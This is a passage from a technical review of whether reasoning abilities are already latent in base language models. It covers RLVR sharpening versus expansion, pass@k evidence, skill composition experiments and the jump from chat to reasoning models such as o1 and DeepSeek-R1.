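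In one sense this is elicitation, since the model could already answer the questions. The more serious error occurs when the model could not answer them. Suppose a model must write "The answer is" followed by one of four letters. Before training, its loss is 3 bits on the wording and 2 bits on the letter, the same as guessing at random. After three examples it has learned the wording, and its total loss has fallen from 5 bits to 2. A researcher who stopped there might report that three examples had removed 60% of the loss and that the skill must have been latent, although the model is still guessing the letter.

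Donoway and colleagues expect this to produce a recognisable pattern in EDL per example, which may fall while the model learns the format, then rise as it learns the task. A small experiment would capture only the fall, which could be mistaken for elicitation. They recommend measuring the loss on the answer alone, or teaching the format separately before measuring.

A pretrained model that has not been fine-tuned often does badly on a test partly because it does not answer in the expected form. Some of the improvement from training 10 to 100 random parameters may therefore have come from correcting the format. A fairer baseline would be the same model with a few solved examples in its prompt, and any improvement over that score would be better evidence of a latent skill.

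## Whether base models already solve what reinforcement learning improves

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can reward a solution only if the model already produces it sometimes. Many researchers conclude that RLVR only makes existing solutions more frequent, an effect they call sharpening. The alternative is expansion, where the trained model solves problems that the base model could not. Researchers usually test this by comparing the base and trained models on pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct.

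### How RLVR changes a model

Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO, which repeats four steps:

1. The model makes a group of attempts at a problem, for example eight.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives the attempt a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average to get the attempt's advantage.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more probable, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less probable.

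The advantage of attempt *i* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If two of the eight attempts are right, r̄ is 0.25 and σ is 0.433. Each right attempt then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. (Developers add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the hardest problems therefore give the model no reward signal. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, 99.2% of groups of eight attempts give no signal.

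The model may still learn to solve such problems. It uses the same weights for every problem, so what it learns from one can help with another. Whether that happens often enough to matter is an empirical question.

### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for sharpening. The paper was a runner-up for the best-paper award at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

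The maths experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They compared each model with a version that other researchers had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems, without supervised fine-tuning first. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K to AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a demanding American school competition. Each model had up to 128 attempts at each problem on the larger benchmarks and 1,024 on AIME24.

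The trained models were ahead with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead with 128 attempts. The starting models also overtook the trained ones in programming and in maths problems with images, although most of these starting models had already been through some post-training.

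In a run of their own, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

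After step 150, pass@1 rose by another 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 on new ones. Over the same period, pass@256 on new problems fell by 4.4 points.

Pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls if training helps with most problems and hurts a few. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises the success rate to 50% on eight of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other two, pass@1 rises to 40% and pass@256 falls to 80%.

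On two sets of problems, the base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

Yue and colleagues also argue that the trained model's solutions already exist in the base model's output. They measured the solutions' perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each successive token. The base model gave the trained model's solutions perplexities as low as those of its own more typical answers. However, this test covered only two problems, and low perplexity does not show that the base model would ever find a solution by itself, because perplexity averages over all the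 tokens in an answer. One crucial token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by only about 1.4%, but makes the base model a million times less likely to write that solution.

Distillation had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model at every *k* tested. One would expect this if the teacher's solutions contained methods that the smaller model did not already use.

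### The 29 problems that training fixed

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong at a temperature of zero before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. They then sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, and it solved all 29 at least once.

The model produced these solutions fairly often. A single sample was right 23.5% of the time on average, and at least one of 16 samples was right 91% of the time (pass@16). At temperature zero, the model's most probable path led to a wrong answer, as GPT-3's sometimes did.

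But GSM8K is an easy benchmark for this model. The 29 problems were also the ones the model solved only after training, and it was probably already close to solving them.

Adding a few solved examples to the prompt raised a base model's score on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the same as the 76.0% that the trained model reached without examples. On MATH-500, which is harder, the examples raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while training raised it to 61.4%. Prompting therefore produced nearly all of the improvement that training did on GSM8K, but only about a third of it on MATH-500.

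Some of the improvement can be in format alone. When Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct briefly, the share of answers that were right and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. When they accepted right answers in any format, the share rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%.

### Right answers by luck

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone who guesses at random has a one in a thousand chance of being right each time, so the chance of at least one right answer in 1,024 tries is

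1 − 0.999^1024 ≈ 64%

Someone guessing evenly among the thousand possible answers, with 1,024 attempts per problem, would solve about 19 of the 30 problems, as many as the trained model did and only four fewer than the base model. Language models don't guess evenly, so they could do better or worse than this by chance. But the number of problems solved in 1,024 attempts is weak evidence of skill.

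Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Pass@k* that the base model got every problem right at least once in 8,192 attempts on a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. They propose counting a problem as solved only if at least a set share of the attempts succeed. Across five kinds of maths problem unlike those in training, the base model solved 14.9% of problems with a threshold of 20% of attempts, and a GRPO-trained model solved 22.7%. With a threshold of 80%, the figures were 1.1% and 12.0%.

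This measure filters out lucky guesses, but also the rare, sound solutions that would be evidence of a latent ability. Telling the two apart requires checking the reasoning.

Yue and colleagues did this by hand for problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. They read every solution that reached the right answer and counted the problems with at least one sound solution. For AIME24, they first asked the base model to answer without reasoning and removed 12 problems that it occasionally got right this way, since these seemed easy to guess.

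| Problems solved in under 5% of attempts | Base model: at least one sound solution | Trained model: at least one sound solution |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME24, without guessable problems | 5 of 6, and one unclear | 4 of 6 |
| Maths problems with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The curves also crossed on programming problems, where a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

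The hand checks make it hard to dismiss the base model's successes as guessing. They are much weaker evidence that the base model can solve more problems than the trained one, because the two models differed by a single problem on AIME24.

Judging a solution is also harder than it sounds. One of the base model's AIME24 solutions that the researchers print as correct counts the residents of a town who own all four of certain items. The final equation has the right form, but the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. It evidently knew the method, but it reached the right answer, 73, only because the two errors cancel.

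### Which crossings hold up

Two curves can cross by chance, especially on a benchmark with only 30 problems. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) retested nine public RLVR models, including four from the collection that Yue and colleagues had used for maths. To count as a crossing, the trained model had to be significantly ahead of its base model at some *k* and significantly behind at a larger one. Only one of the nine met this standard, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for the number of tests. The other curves may still cross, since a test on 1,000 problems can miss a small difference.

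The limit on answer length also affects the result. The checking program marks an answer as wrong if the model reaches the limit before finishing, and base models tend to write longer answers. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B with its starting model on the same problems at three limits. At 8,000 tokens, the starting model ran out of space in 30.6% of its attempts and DeepScaleR in 12.2%, and the curves did not cross. At 16,000 tokens they crossed, but the later deficit was too small to meet the standard. At 32,000 tokens, where few answers were cut short, they crossed clearly.

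With this higher limit and 1,060 new competition problems, DeepScaleR-1.5B and ProRL-1.5B fell behind their shared starting model somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters did not fall significantly behind theirs in 128 attempts. Yang also ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with four different settings and tested the resulting models on 3,000 problems. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096.

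The deficits came from a small number of problems. Of the problems the starting model could solve, 2 to 3% dropped to no successes after training, while others of the same difficulty improved several-fold. For example, the starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On problems like the second, the trained models kept giving the same wrong answer. Even when Yang supplied up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, the models failed on most of these problems.

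*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives a possible reason. On a problem with few right solutions, a model can settle on a wrong approach during training before it has sampled a right one. By then, right solutions may be so rare in its samples that training never rewards them.

On this evidence, sharpening is real but not uniform. Training makes most hard problems easier for the model but a few much harder, and those few pull its curve below the base model's.

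### Longer training and other tasks

ProRL argues that RLVR expands what a model can solve if training runs long enough. Yang's results count against the idea that long training removes the crossing, since ProRL-1.5B still fell behind its starting model as the number of attempts grew. Du and colleagues found some support for longer training. When they trained a model for another 2,000 steps after its progress had apparently stopped, its accuracy, counting correct answers in any format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They did not show that the base model was unable to solve those extra problems with more attempts.

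The result also depends on the task and the size of the model. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter base model overtook its trained version on AIME problems as the number of attempts, *k*, grew, but a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model throughout. On a synthetic logic puzzle, both trained models stayed ahead at large *k*. The paper suggests that pretraining data contains fewer such puzzles than maths problems, which would leave more for reinforcement learning to add.

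The most striking claim that reinforcement learning expands a model's abilities concerns agents that answer questions by searching through documents. In *KARL* (March 2026), Databricks trained GLM 4.5 Air to write reports from biomedical papers. After three rounds of training, the trained model's best of two attempts scored higher on average than the starting model's best of sixteen.

In a second experiment, on questions that require a long search for one person or thing, Databricks trained the model only on questions that it had initially answered correctly in some but not all of 16 attempts. After training, the model could solve 37.2% of the questions on which it had initially failed all 16 times. These results suggest that training on problems a model can already solve can extend the range of problems it can solve, because what it learns from one question may carry over to others. *Understanding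 Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues instead that such training cannot extend that range.

But sixteen attempts are too few to settle the matter. If a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, it will fail 16 times in a row 44% of the time. Some of the 37.2% would therefore have moved out of the unsolved group if Databricks had run the starting model another 16 times. In maths, the curves often cross only after many more attempts. GLM 4.5 Air was also already a working agent with extensive post-training, so the comparison is weak evidence of what its base model could do.

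Part of the improvement comes from better summaries. During a long search, the agent must repeatedly summarise what it has found to free up space in its context window. When Databricks had the trained model write the summaries and the starting model do the searching, accuracy rose from 44% to 54%. Better summaries help at many points in a search, and small gains at each step of a long task can make a very unlikely success fairly common.

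A little outside help can also enable a model to solve problems it previously couldn't. Cai and colleagues tested ordinary RLVR on five starting models and found that it lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average. They then tried three rounds of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, each time fine-tuning the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems that it had rarely or never solved in 256 attempts. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points. The solutions may have taught the model new methods or helped it use ones it already had. Either way, failing a problem 256 times did not mean that the model needed a lot of help to solve it.

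### Reinforcement learning early in pretraining

If RLVR only sharpens abilities a model already has, it should do little for a model that has barely begun pretraining. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues tested this in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (June 2026). They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, about 20% of them maths, and ran GRPO on checkpoints saved along the way.

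The checkpoint trained on only 4 billion tokens solved about 2% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, with eight solved examples in its prompt. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 18%, with no examples in the prompt. From 10 billion tokens onwards, reinforcement learning alone did about as well on the first attempt as the usual supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, although the model had never trained on the worked solutions used for fine-tuning.

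The 18% comes from a favourable run. For some checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning succeeded with some random seeds and failed with others, and Bansal and colleagues report the successful runs in their main results. In a failed run at 4 billion tokens, the score on held-out training problems levelled off at 10%, which the model earned just by using the right format. The model's pass@1 on GSM8K barely improved and its pass@32 got worse. The reward during training looked almost the same in the failed and successful runs, so the failure could not be detected from it. By 10 billion tokens, success no longer depended on the seed.

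In the successful runs, direct reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning on the same problems, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell slightly. Bansal and colleagues conclude that sharpening is a side effect of the earlier fine-tuning, and that reinforcement learning by itself expands what a model can do.

This explanation does not fit the earlier results. The maths models that Yue and colleagues tested had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and their curves crossed anyway. A simpler explanation is that 32 attempts are too few to reveal a crossing. The four models that Yang trained from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell behind only at around 200 attempts, so a test that stopped at 32 would have missed the crossing. Fine-tuning had also raised pass@32 considerably before reinforcement learning began, leaving less room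 for improvement.

It is also unclear whether the ability behind the 18% was latent. The training set contained about 80,000 examples. If the run completed all ten planned passes, with 32 attempts at each example per pass, the model made nearly 26 million attempts. That is about five times as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero made, and enough for a model to learn a good deal it could not do before.

Other results show how much depended on pretraining. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k generally scored higher after reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH benchmark, direct reinforcement learning brought smaller gains and did worse than the usual sequence. Increasing the model's size to 4 billion parameters raised its scores, but it gained no more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining made that gain much larger. Reinforcement learning evidently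 needed something to build on, but that could have been simpler skills rather than complete solutions.

### What pass@k can show about latency

If a base model produces a sound solution in 256 attempts, anyone who can run 256 attempts and recognise the right one can get that solution from it. Picking one attempt out of 256 takes up to 8 bits of information per problem, which in these experiments come from an answer key or a set of tests. A student who doesn't know the answer gets little benefit from a model that is right once in 256 tries. Even where reinforcement learning adds no new solutions, it gives the student a model that is often right the first time.

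Failing to find a solution shows less than finding one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a problem as beyond a model if the model fails all 128 attempts. That shows only, with 95% confidence, that the model's success rate on that problem is below about 2.3%. A model with a 1% success rate would fail all 128 attempts 28% of the time. Sampling can also miss an ability that another method would bring out, as it did with some of the password-locked models.

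A rise in pass@k after training does not prove that the model gained new capabilities either. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 5%, pass@32 rises from 3% to 81%, even if the model is only repeating a solution it used to produce once in a thousand attempts. Researchers would need thousands of base model samples for each newly solved problem to tell whether the solution is new, and few studies have drawn that many.

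Even when a base model and its reinforcement-learned version solve the same problem, they may use different methods. Most maths problems can be solved in several ways, and pass@k measures only whether at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Showing that training amplified a method the base model already had would require comparing the two models' reasoning on the same problem.

The evidence that abilities are already latent in base models is fairly strong for school and competition maths. Given a few hundred attempts, base models solve most of the problems on which RLVR improves performance, and hand checks suggest that much of their reasoning is sound. For long searches and for models early in pretraining, the tests stopped at 16 or 32 attempts, so it is unclear whether training drew out an existing ability or created a new one.

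## Skills a model has separately but cannot combine

A model may be able to carry out every step of a solution but never produce the complete solution. It is unclear whether such a model has a latent ability to solve the problem. Researchers mostly study this with invented skills, because nobody knows which combinations of ordinary skills appeared in a model's pretraining data.

### Teaching f and g but not f(g(x))

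In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that change a string of letters. The functions had uninformative names such as func_16. One removes adjacent repeated letters, which turns "hello" into "helo". Another adds the string's mirror image, which turns "helo" into "helooleh". Applied in the opposite order, the same two functions turn "hello" into "heloleh", so a model that combines them must get the order right.

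1. The researchers show the model a function's code and a string, ask for the output, and keep the correct answers. They then delete the code from the prompts and fine-tune the model on these answers, so it has to remember what each function does.
2. They divide the functions into two groups. The model trains by reinforcement learning on problems that nest two functions from the first group, with a reward only for the right final string.
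3. They test the model on nested functions from the second group. It has learned each of these functions separately but has never trained on a combination of them.

For comparison, the researchers trained one copy by reinforcement learning on single functions only. They trained another on the same nested problems by rejection fine-tuning, a form of SFT in which the model makes several attempts and trains on the correct ones.

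| Second stage of training | Two nested functions | Three nested functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on two nested functions | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two nested functions | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on four nested functions from 1% to about 15%, although the model had never trained on more than two at once.

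The model's mistakes changed too. Before reinforcement learning, more than half of its answers to problems with three functions ignored the nesting, for example by applying only one function. Afterwards none did, and most of its errors came from misapplying one of the functions.

The new skill carried over to Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of problems with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on nested string functions, but not on Countdown, it solved 35%. A model that had the string training but hadn't learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

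Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught the model a new skill. Their results for five functions are better evidence for this than their results for three, because the model already got about 5% of the three-function problems right beforehand. With five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024, whereas on ordinary maths problems the base model usually catches up with more attempts.

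But a general ability to work through nested functions may have been latent. Llama's pretraining data probably included a lot of code that contains them. The first stage then trained Llama on about 116,000 answers that each used a single function, which may have taught it to stop after one. If so, reinforcement learning partly undid that effect. Putting a few solved nested problems in the prompt would be a useful control.

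### What a model learns from failed attempts

Rejection fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used the same nested problems, so the choice of problems doesn't explain the large gap between them. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied a similar gap in a setting where they could check every step. They trained a small transformer from scratch on rules for shortening strings, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". During reinforcement learning, it began to combine rules and replaced "bae" with "a" in one step. Rejection fine-tuning produced some valid shortcuts, but many more invalid ones.

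The difference comes from how the two methods use failures. Suppose four of a model's eight attempts are right, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the right attempts and three of the wrong ones. Under GRPO, each right attempt has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. The advantages of the attempts with the shortcut sum to 1 − 3 = −2, so the shortcut becomes less probable. Rejection fine-tuning discards the wrong attempts and trains on the four right ones, including the one with the shortcut.

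The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each, while after reinforcement learning it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. However, Abdulsalam and colleagues had designed these problems so that the ordinary step-by-step solution would not fit into the 256 tokens allowed. The pretrained model may have run out of tokens even though it could carry out every step. Reinforcement learning taught it shorter solutions, which is a real gain, but the pretrained model's failure is weak evidence that it could not have solved the problems with more tokens.

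### When reinforcement learning fails to combine skills

Other experiments found no such gain. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on separate maths skills often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required combining two of them. This agrees with the string experiment, where training on single functions did little to improve performance on nested ones.

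Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) report a result in *Select and Improve* that is harder to reconcile with it. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on a kind of arithmetic with disguised numbers, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning helped a lot if the fine-tuning had included chains of two. If it had included only separate problems, reinforcement learning did not help at all, even though the model could solve them and was now training directly on chains.

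*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes an explanation for the disagreement and tests it on three small language models. The task uses two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. The other adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum, so 82134 becomes 12134. Each test problem requires a sequence of two to four operations that includes both kinds.

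Qu fine-tuned the models on the two operations separately until they carried out each almost perfectly, then trained some copies on 100 or 300 examples of combined operations. Qu tested every copy on 150 new problems, with 64 attempts at each, before and after the same course of reinforcement learning. An attempt counted as correct only if every intermediate string was right. The table shows the share of correct attempts before and after reinforcement learning, with the "after" figure averaged over three runs.

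| Model | No combined examples | 100 combined examples | 300 combined examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 75.1% → 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 19.2% → 86.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

Without combined examples, none of the models solved any test problems before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, both Qwen models still solved none, while Gemma solved almost half. Qu found in Gemma's training logs that the model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning began. These rare successes gave the training something to reward.

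The test had missed them because it was too small. A model that can solve 0.3% of problems within 64 attempts has a 64% chance (0.997^150) of solving none in a test of 150. Qu looked for the explanation only after seeing the result. Qu also gives no such count for the Qwen models, so the evidence that early successes made the difference comes mainly from one model.

After training, Gemma solved 50.0% of problems at least once in 64 attempts and got 47.6% right per attempt, so it solved a given problem either nearly every time or never. These figures are averages over three runs, and they don't show whether each run mastered about half of the problems or some runs mastered most of them and others very few.

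### Three conditions before training

Qu argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on two properties of the starting model. One is how often it produces complete solutions, measured by pass@k for as many attempts as the researcher can afford. The other is how well it carries out the separate steps. If it performs step *j* correctly with probability qⱼ when told exactly what to do, Qu's measure of the second property is

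c = min(q₁, q₂, …, qₘ)

The measure uses the minimum because one missing step is enough to spoil a solution. Together, the two properties give three conditions:

- **Amplification:** the model can do the steps and sometimes produces complete solutions. Reinforcement learning makes those solutions more frequent.
- **Composition-limited:** the model can do the steps but rarely or never puts them together. Reinforcement learning works only if it finds some complete solutions to reward.
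- **Acquisition-limited:** the model cannot do at least one of the steps, and usually has to learn it first.

Qwen3-1.7B passed through all three. After Qu taught it only to move the first digit, it did this perfectly but never added 3 correctly, so *c* was zero. It solved no combined problems before or after reinforcement learning, which made it acquisition-limited. After training on both operations, *c* was 1, but the model still produced no complete solutions, and reinforcement learning did not change that. It was now composition-limited, and more practice on the separate operations would probably not have helped.

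After training on 100 examples that combined the skills, the model began to combine them itself. It could solve 18.0% of the test problems within 64 attempts, and reinforcement learning raised this to 48.2%, so reinforcement learning did more than make the model's existing solutions more frequent. With 300 examples, the model could solve 89.3% within 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, which raised this to 100% and the share of correct attempts from 75.1% to 98.8%. In this case, reinforcement learning mostly amplified an ability the model already had.

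The conditions have no sharp boundaries, and Qu has no principled way to choose the thresholds. It is also unclear whether the second measure adds much to the first. Some copies had never practised adding 3 by itself but had trained on 300 combined examples that included it. They scored close to zero when asked only to add 3, yet they used the operation correctly inside some combined solutions. Reinforcement learning raised their share of correct attempts from at most 0.5% to between 17% and 40%. Testing a step separately can therefore miss a skill that the model has in context, much as the models trained on invented biographies could state a fact only after the text that usually came before it.

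Another comparison shows that having learned both operations separately helped models learn from the combined examples. After 100 of these examples, copies that had also learned both operations separately succeeded on between 5% and 55% of attempts. Copies that had not learned to add 3 never succeeded, and reinforcement learning did not help them.

So the combination was not latent in the two Qwen models, in the sense that Qu's course of reinforcement learning did not bring it out. The models could learn it from 100 examples, but this doesn't show that it was latent, because the examples demonstrated exactly what had been missing. For Gemma, the answer depends on how many problems were sampled. The combination never appeared in 64 attempts at each of 150 problems, but it appeared very rarely in 64 attempts at each of 2,000, and reinforcement learning could build on it.

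### How a rare first success makes a gain look sudden

When a model succeeds very rarely, most steps of reinforcement learning include no success to reward. Progress is slowest at the start and speeds up as the model improves, so accuracy can stay flat for a long time and then rise sharply.

In Sun, Cao and colleagues' *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model had to write programs for an imaginary robot factory in an invented programming language. Each training step used 768 attempts. With a success rate of 0.01%, the model would succeed about once every 13 steps. At 1% it would succeed nearly eight times per step, and at 10% about 77 times.

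Steady progress can look abrupt. If training doubles the odds of success at regular intervals, starting from 1 in 20,000, the model succeeds about 5% of the time after ten doublings, which is hard to tell from zero on most graphs. After seven more doublings, it succeeds 87% of the time.

The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the factory problems in 128 attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. Sun and colleagues then rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed. After this warm-up, they went back to rewarding only programs that passed every test. The model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

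They call this grokking, but this model was failing even its training problems until shortly before the jump, whereas the addition networks described earlier had perfect training accuracy long before theirs. The jump is poor evidence that the model already had the finished ability. The warm-up had given it information about partly correct programs, and the long plateau allowed hundreds of thousands of further attempts.

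Easier problems can supply the first successes instead. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped network to the end of one of its branches. With ten branches of ten points each, the model never succeeded. It still never succeeded after four kinds of reinforcement learning, including three with features meant to help when rewards are rare. Ordinary reinforcement learning worked when they mixed in an equal number of networks with five branches of five points each.

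Easier problems helped only if they required the same method as the hard ones. When the mixture included networks with only two branches, the model often explored two branches of the large network and then stopped. When it included networks with branches only two points long, the model learned to look up the answer directly and never learned to backtrack.

The mix of training problems can also affect whether a model learns to combine its skills gradually or suddenly. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analysed a simplified transformer that performs every step perfectly from the start and has to learn only how to chain the steps. It improves steadily if the training problems get longer gradually, because learning one length makes the next learnable, but if there are large gaps between the lengths, its progress plateaus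 for long periods and then jumps.

### Making each step more reliable

Wang and colleagues argued in February 2026 that reinforcement learning may also make long solutions possible without teaching a model anything about how to combine steps. If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of getting them all right is pⁿ, as with the tokens of a long answer.

On a ten-step task, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time solves the whole task 0.6% of the time. At 95% per step, it solves the task about 60% of the time. A moderate improvement at each step makes a complete solution about a hundred times more frequent.

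At a 0.6% success rate, the capability still counts as latent for anyone who can sample 1,000 attempts, since at least one would almost certainly be right. With 40 steps, the same improvement raises the success rate from about one in 750 million to 13%. No realistic amount of sampling would have found the solution beforehand, although the model could already do each step more often than not. Making individual steps more reliable can therefore expand what the model can do as a whole.

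To test the argument, Wang and colleagues invented four systems of symbols, including one based on the moves of a Rubik's cube. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models by reinforcement learning on single operations and tested them on sequences of two to five. Of the problems that the starting models had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% at least one time in eight. On that 22.6%, they were right about 60% of the time on average. The product of a model's accuracies on the separate steps predicted its accuracy on whole problems fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

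The formula's predictions are far too high in the other experiments. After reinforcement learning on single string functions, Llama got about 90% of them right, so the formula predicts 81% for two nested functions, but Llama scored under 25%. Qu's models performed each operation almost perfectly, so the formula predicts nearly 100% on combinations, but they scored zero. The formula assumes that the model attempts every step in the right order, which Llama often did not do.

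The kind of combination may explain part of the difference. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to update data structures such as lists and search trees. Training on single insertions slightly improved performance on long series of insertions. Training on single operations helped little or not at all when a series mixed insertions with deletions. Training on whole series improved performance on both the series and the single operations.

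They also proved a limit on what accuracy on single steps can guarantee:

chance of failure ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the model's error rate on single-step problems, and *C* measures how poorly those problems cover the situations that arise in a long solution. With perfect coverage, *C* equals the number of steps, so a model with a 1% error rate fails at most 10% of the time on a ten-step problem. If some situations are ten times rarer in the single-step problems than in the long solutions, *C* rises to 100 and the limit rises to 100%, which no longer rules out any failure rate. For example, a model that has practised deletions on tidy lists can still make mistakes on a list produced by its own previous step.

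Training on combinations avoids this problem, and it also works on ordinary maths. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the answer to the first became part of the second. When tested on three joined problems, a model with 4 billion parameters got 40.3% right after training on the original problems and 69.4% after training on pairs. A model with 14 billion parameters got 70.1% and 80.4%.

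## The jump from chat models to reasoning models

A competition maths problem can take dozens of steps, and a model that makes a mistake has to notice it and try something else. Chat models rarely did this. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, which performed about as well and had open weights.

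Many researchers think this jump released an ability that chat models already had. Their main evidence came soon after R1, when two groups reproduced much of the gain by fine-tuning an existing chat model on about a thousand examples.

### Scores before and after

The table gives scores from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) and DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were the two companies' chat models at the time.

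| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition maths) | 9.3% | 74.4% | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 50.6% | 77.3% | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 88.0% | 90.8% | 88.5% | 90.8% |

The gains were largest in maths, where solutions are long. They were smaller on MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge and on which the chat models already scored close to the top of the scale. The improvement did not extend to every kind of reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* reports that o1 got only modest scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

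Leaked test problems do not explain the jump. On problems from AIME 2025, which appeared after R1's training, R1 solved 11.3 out of 15 on average, compared with 3.3 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6.2 for human participants. As of late 2026, the leading models have largely solved competition benchmarks of this kind.

OpenAI did not publish its training method, so R1 is the better case for studying which capabilities were present before reasoning training. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to its base model, without any supervised fine-tuning. The model earned rewards for right answers and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. Its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME24 and from about 55% to 90% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. The base model could therefore already solve some AIME24 problems on the first attempt, and more than half of the hardest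 MATH problems.

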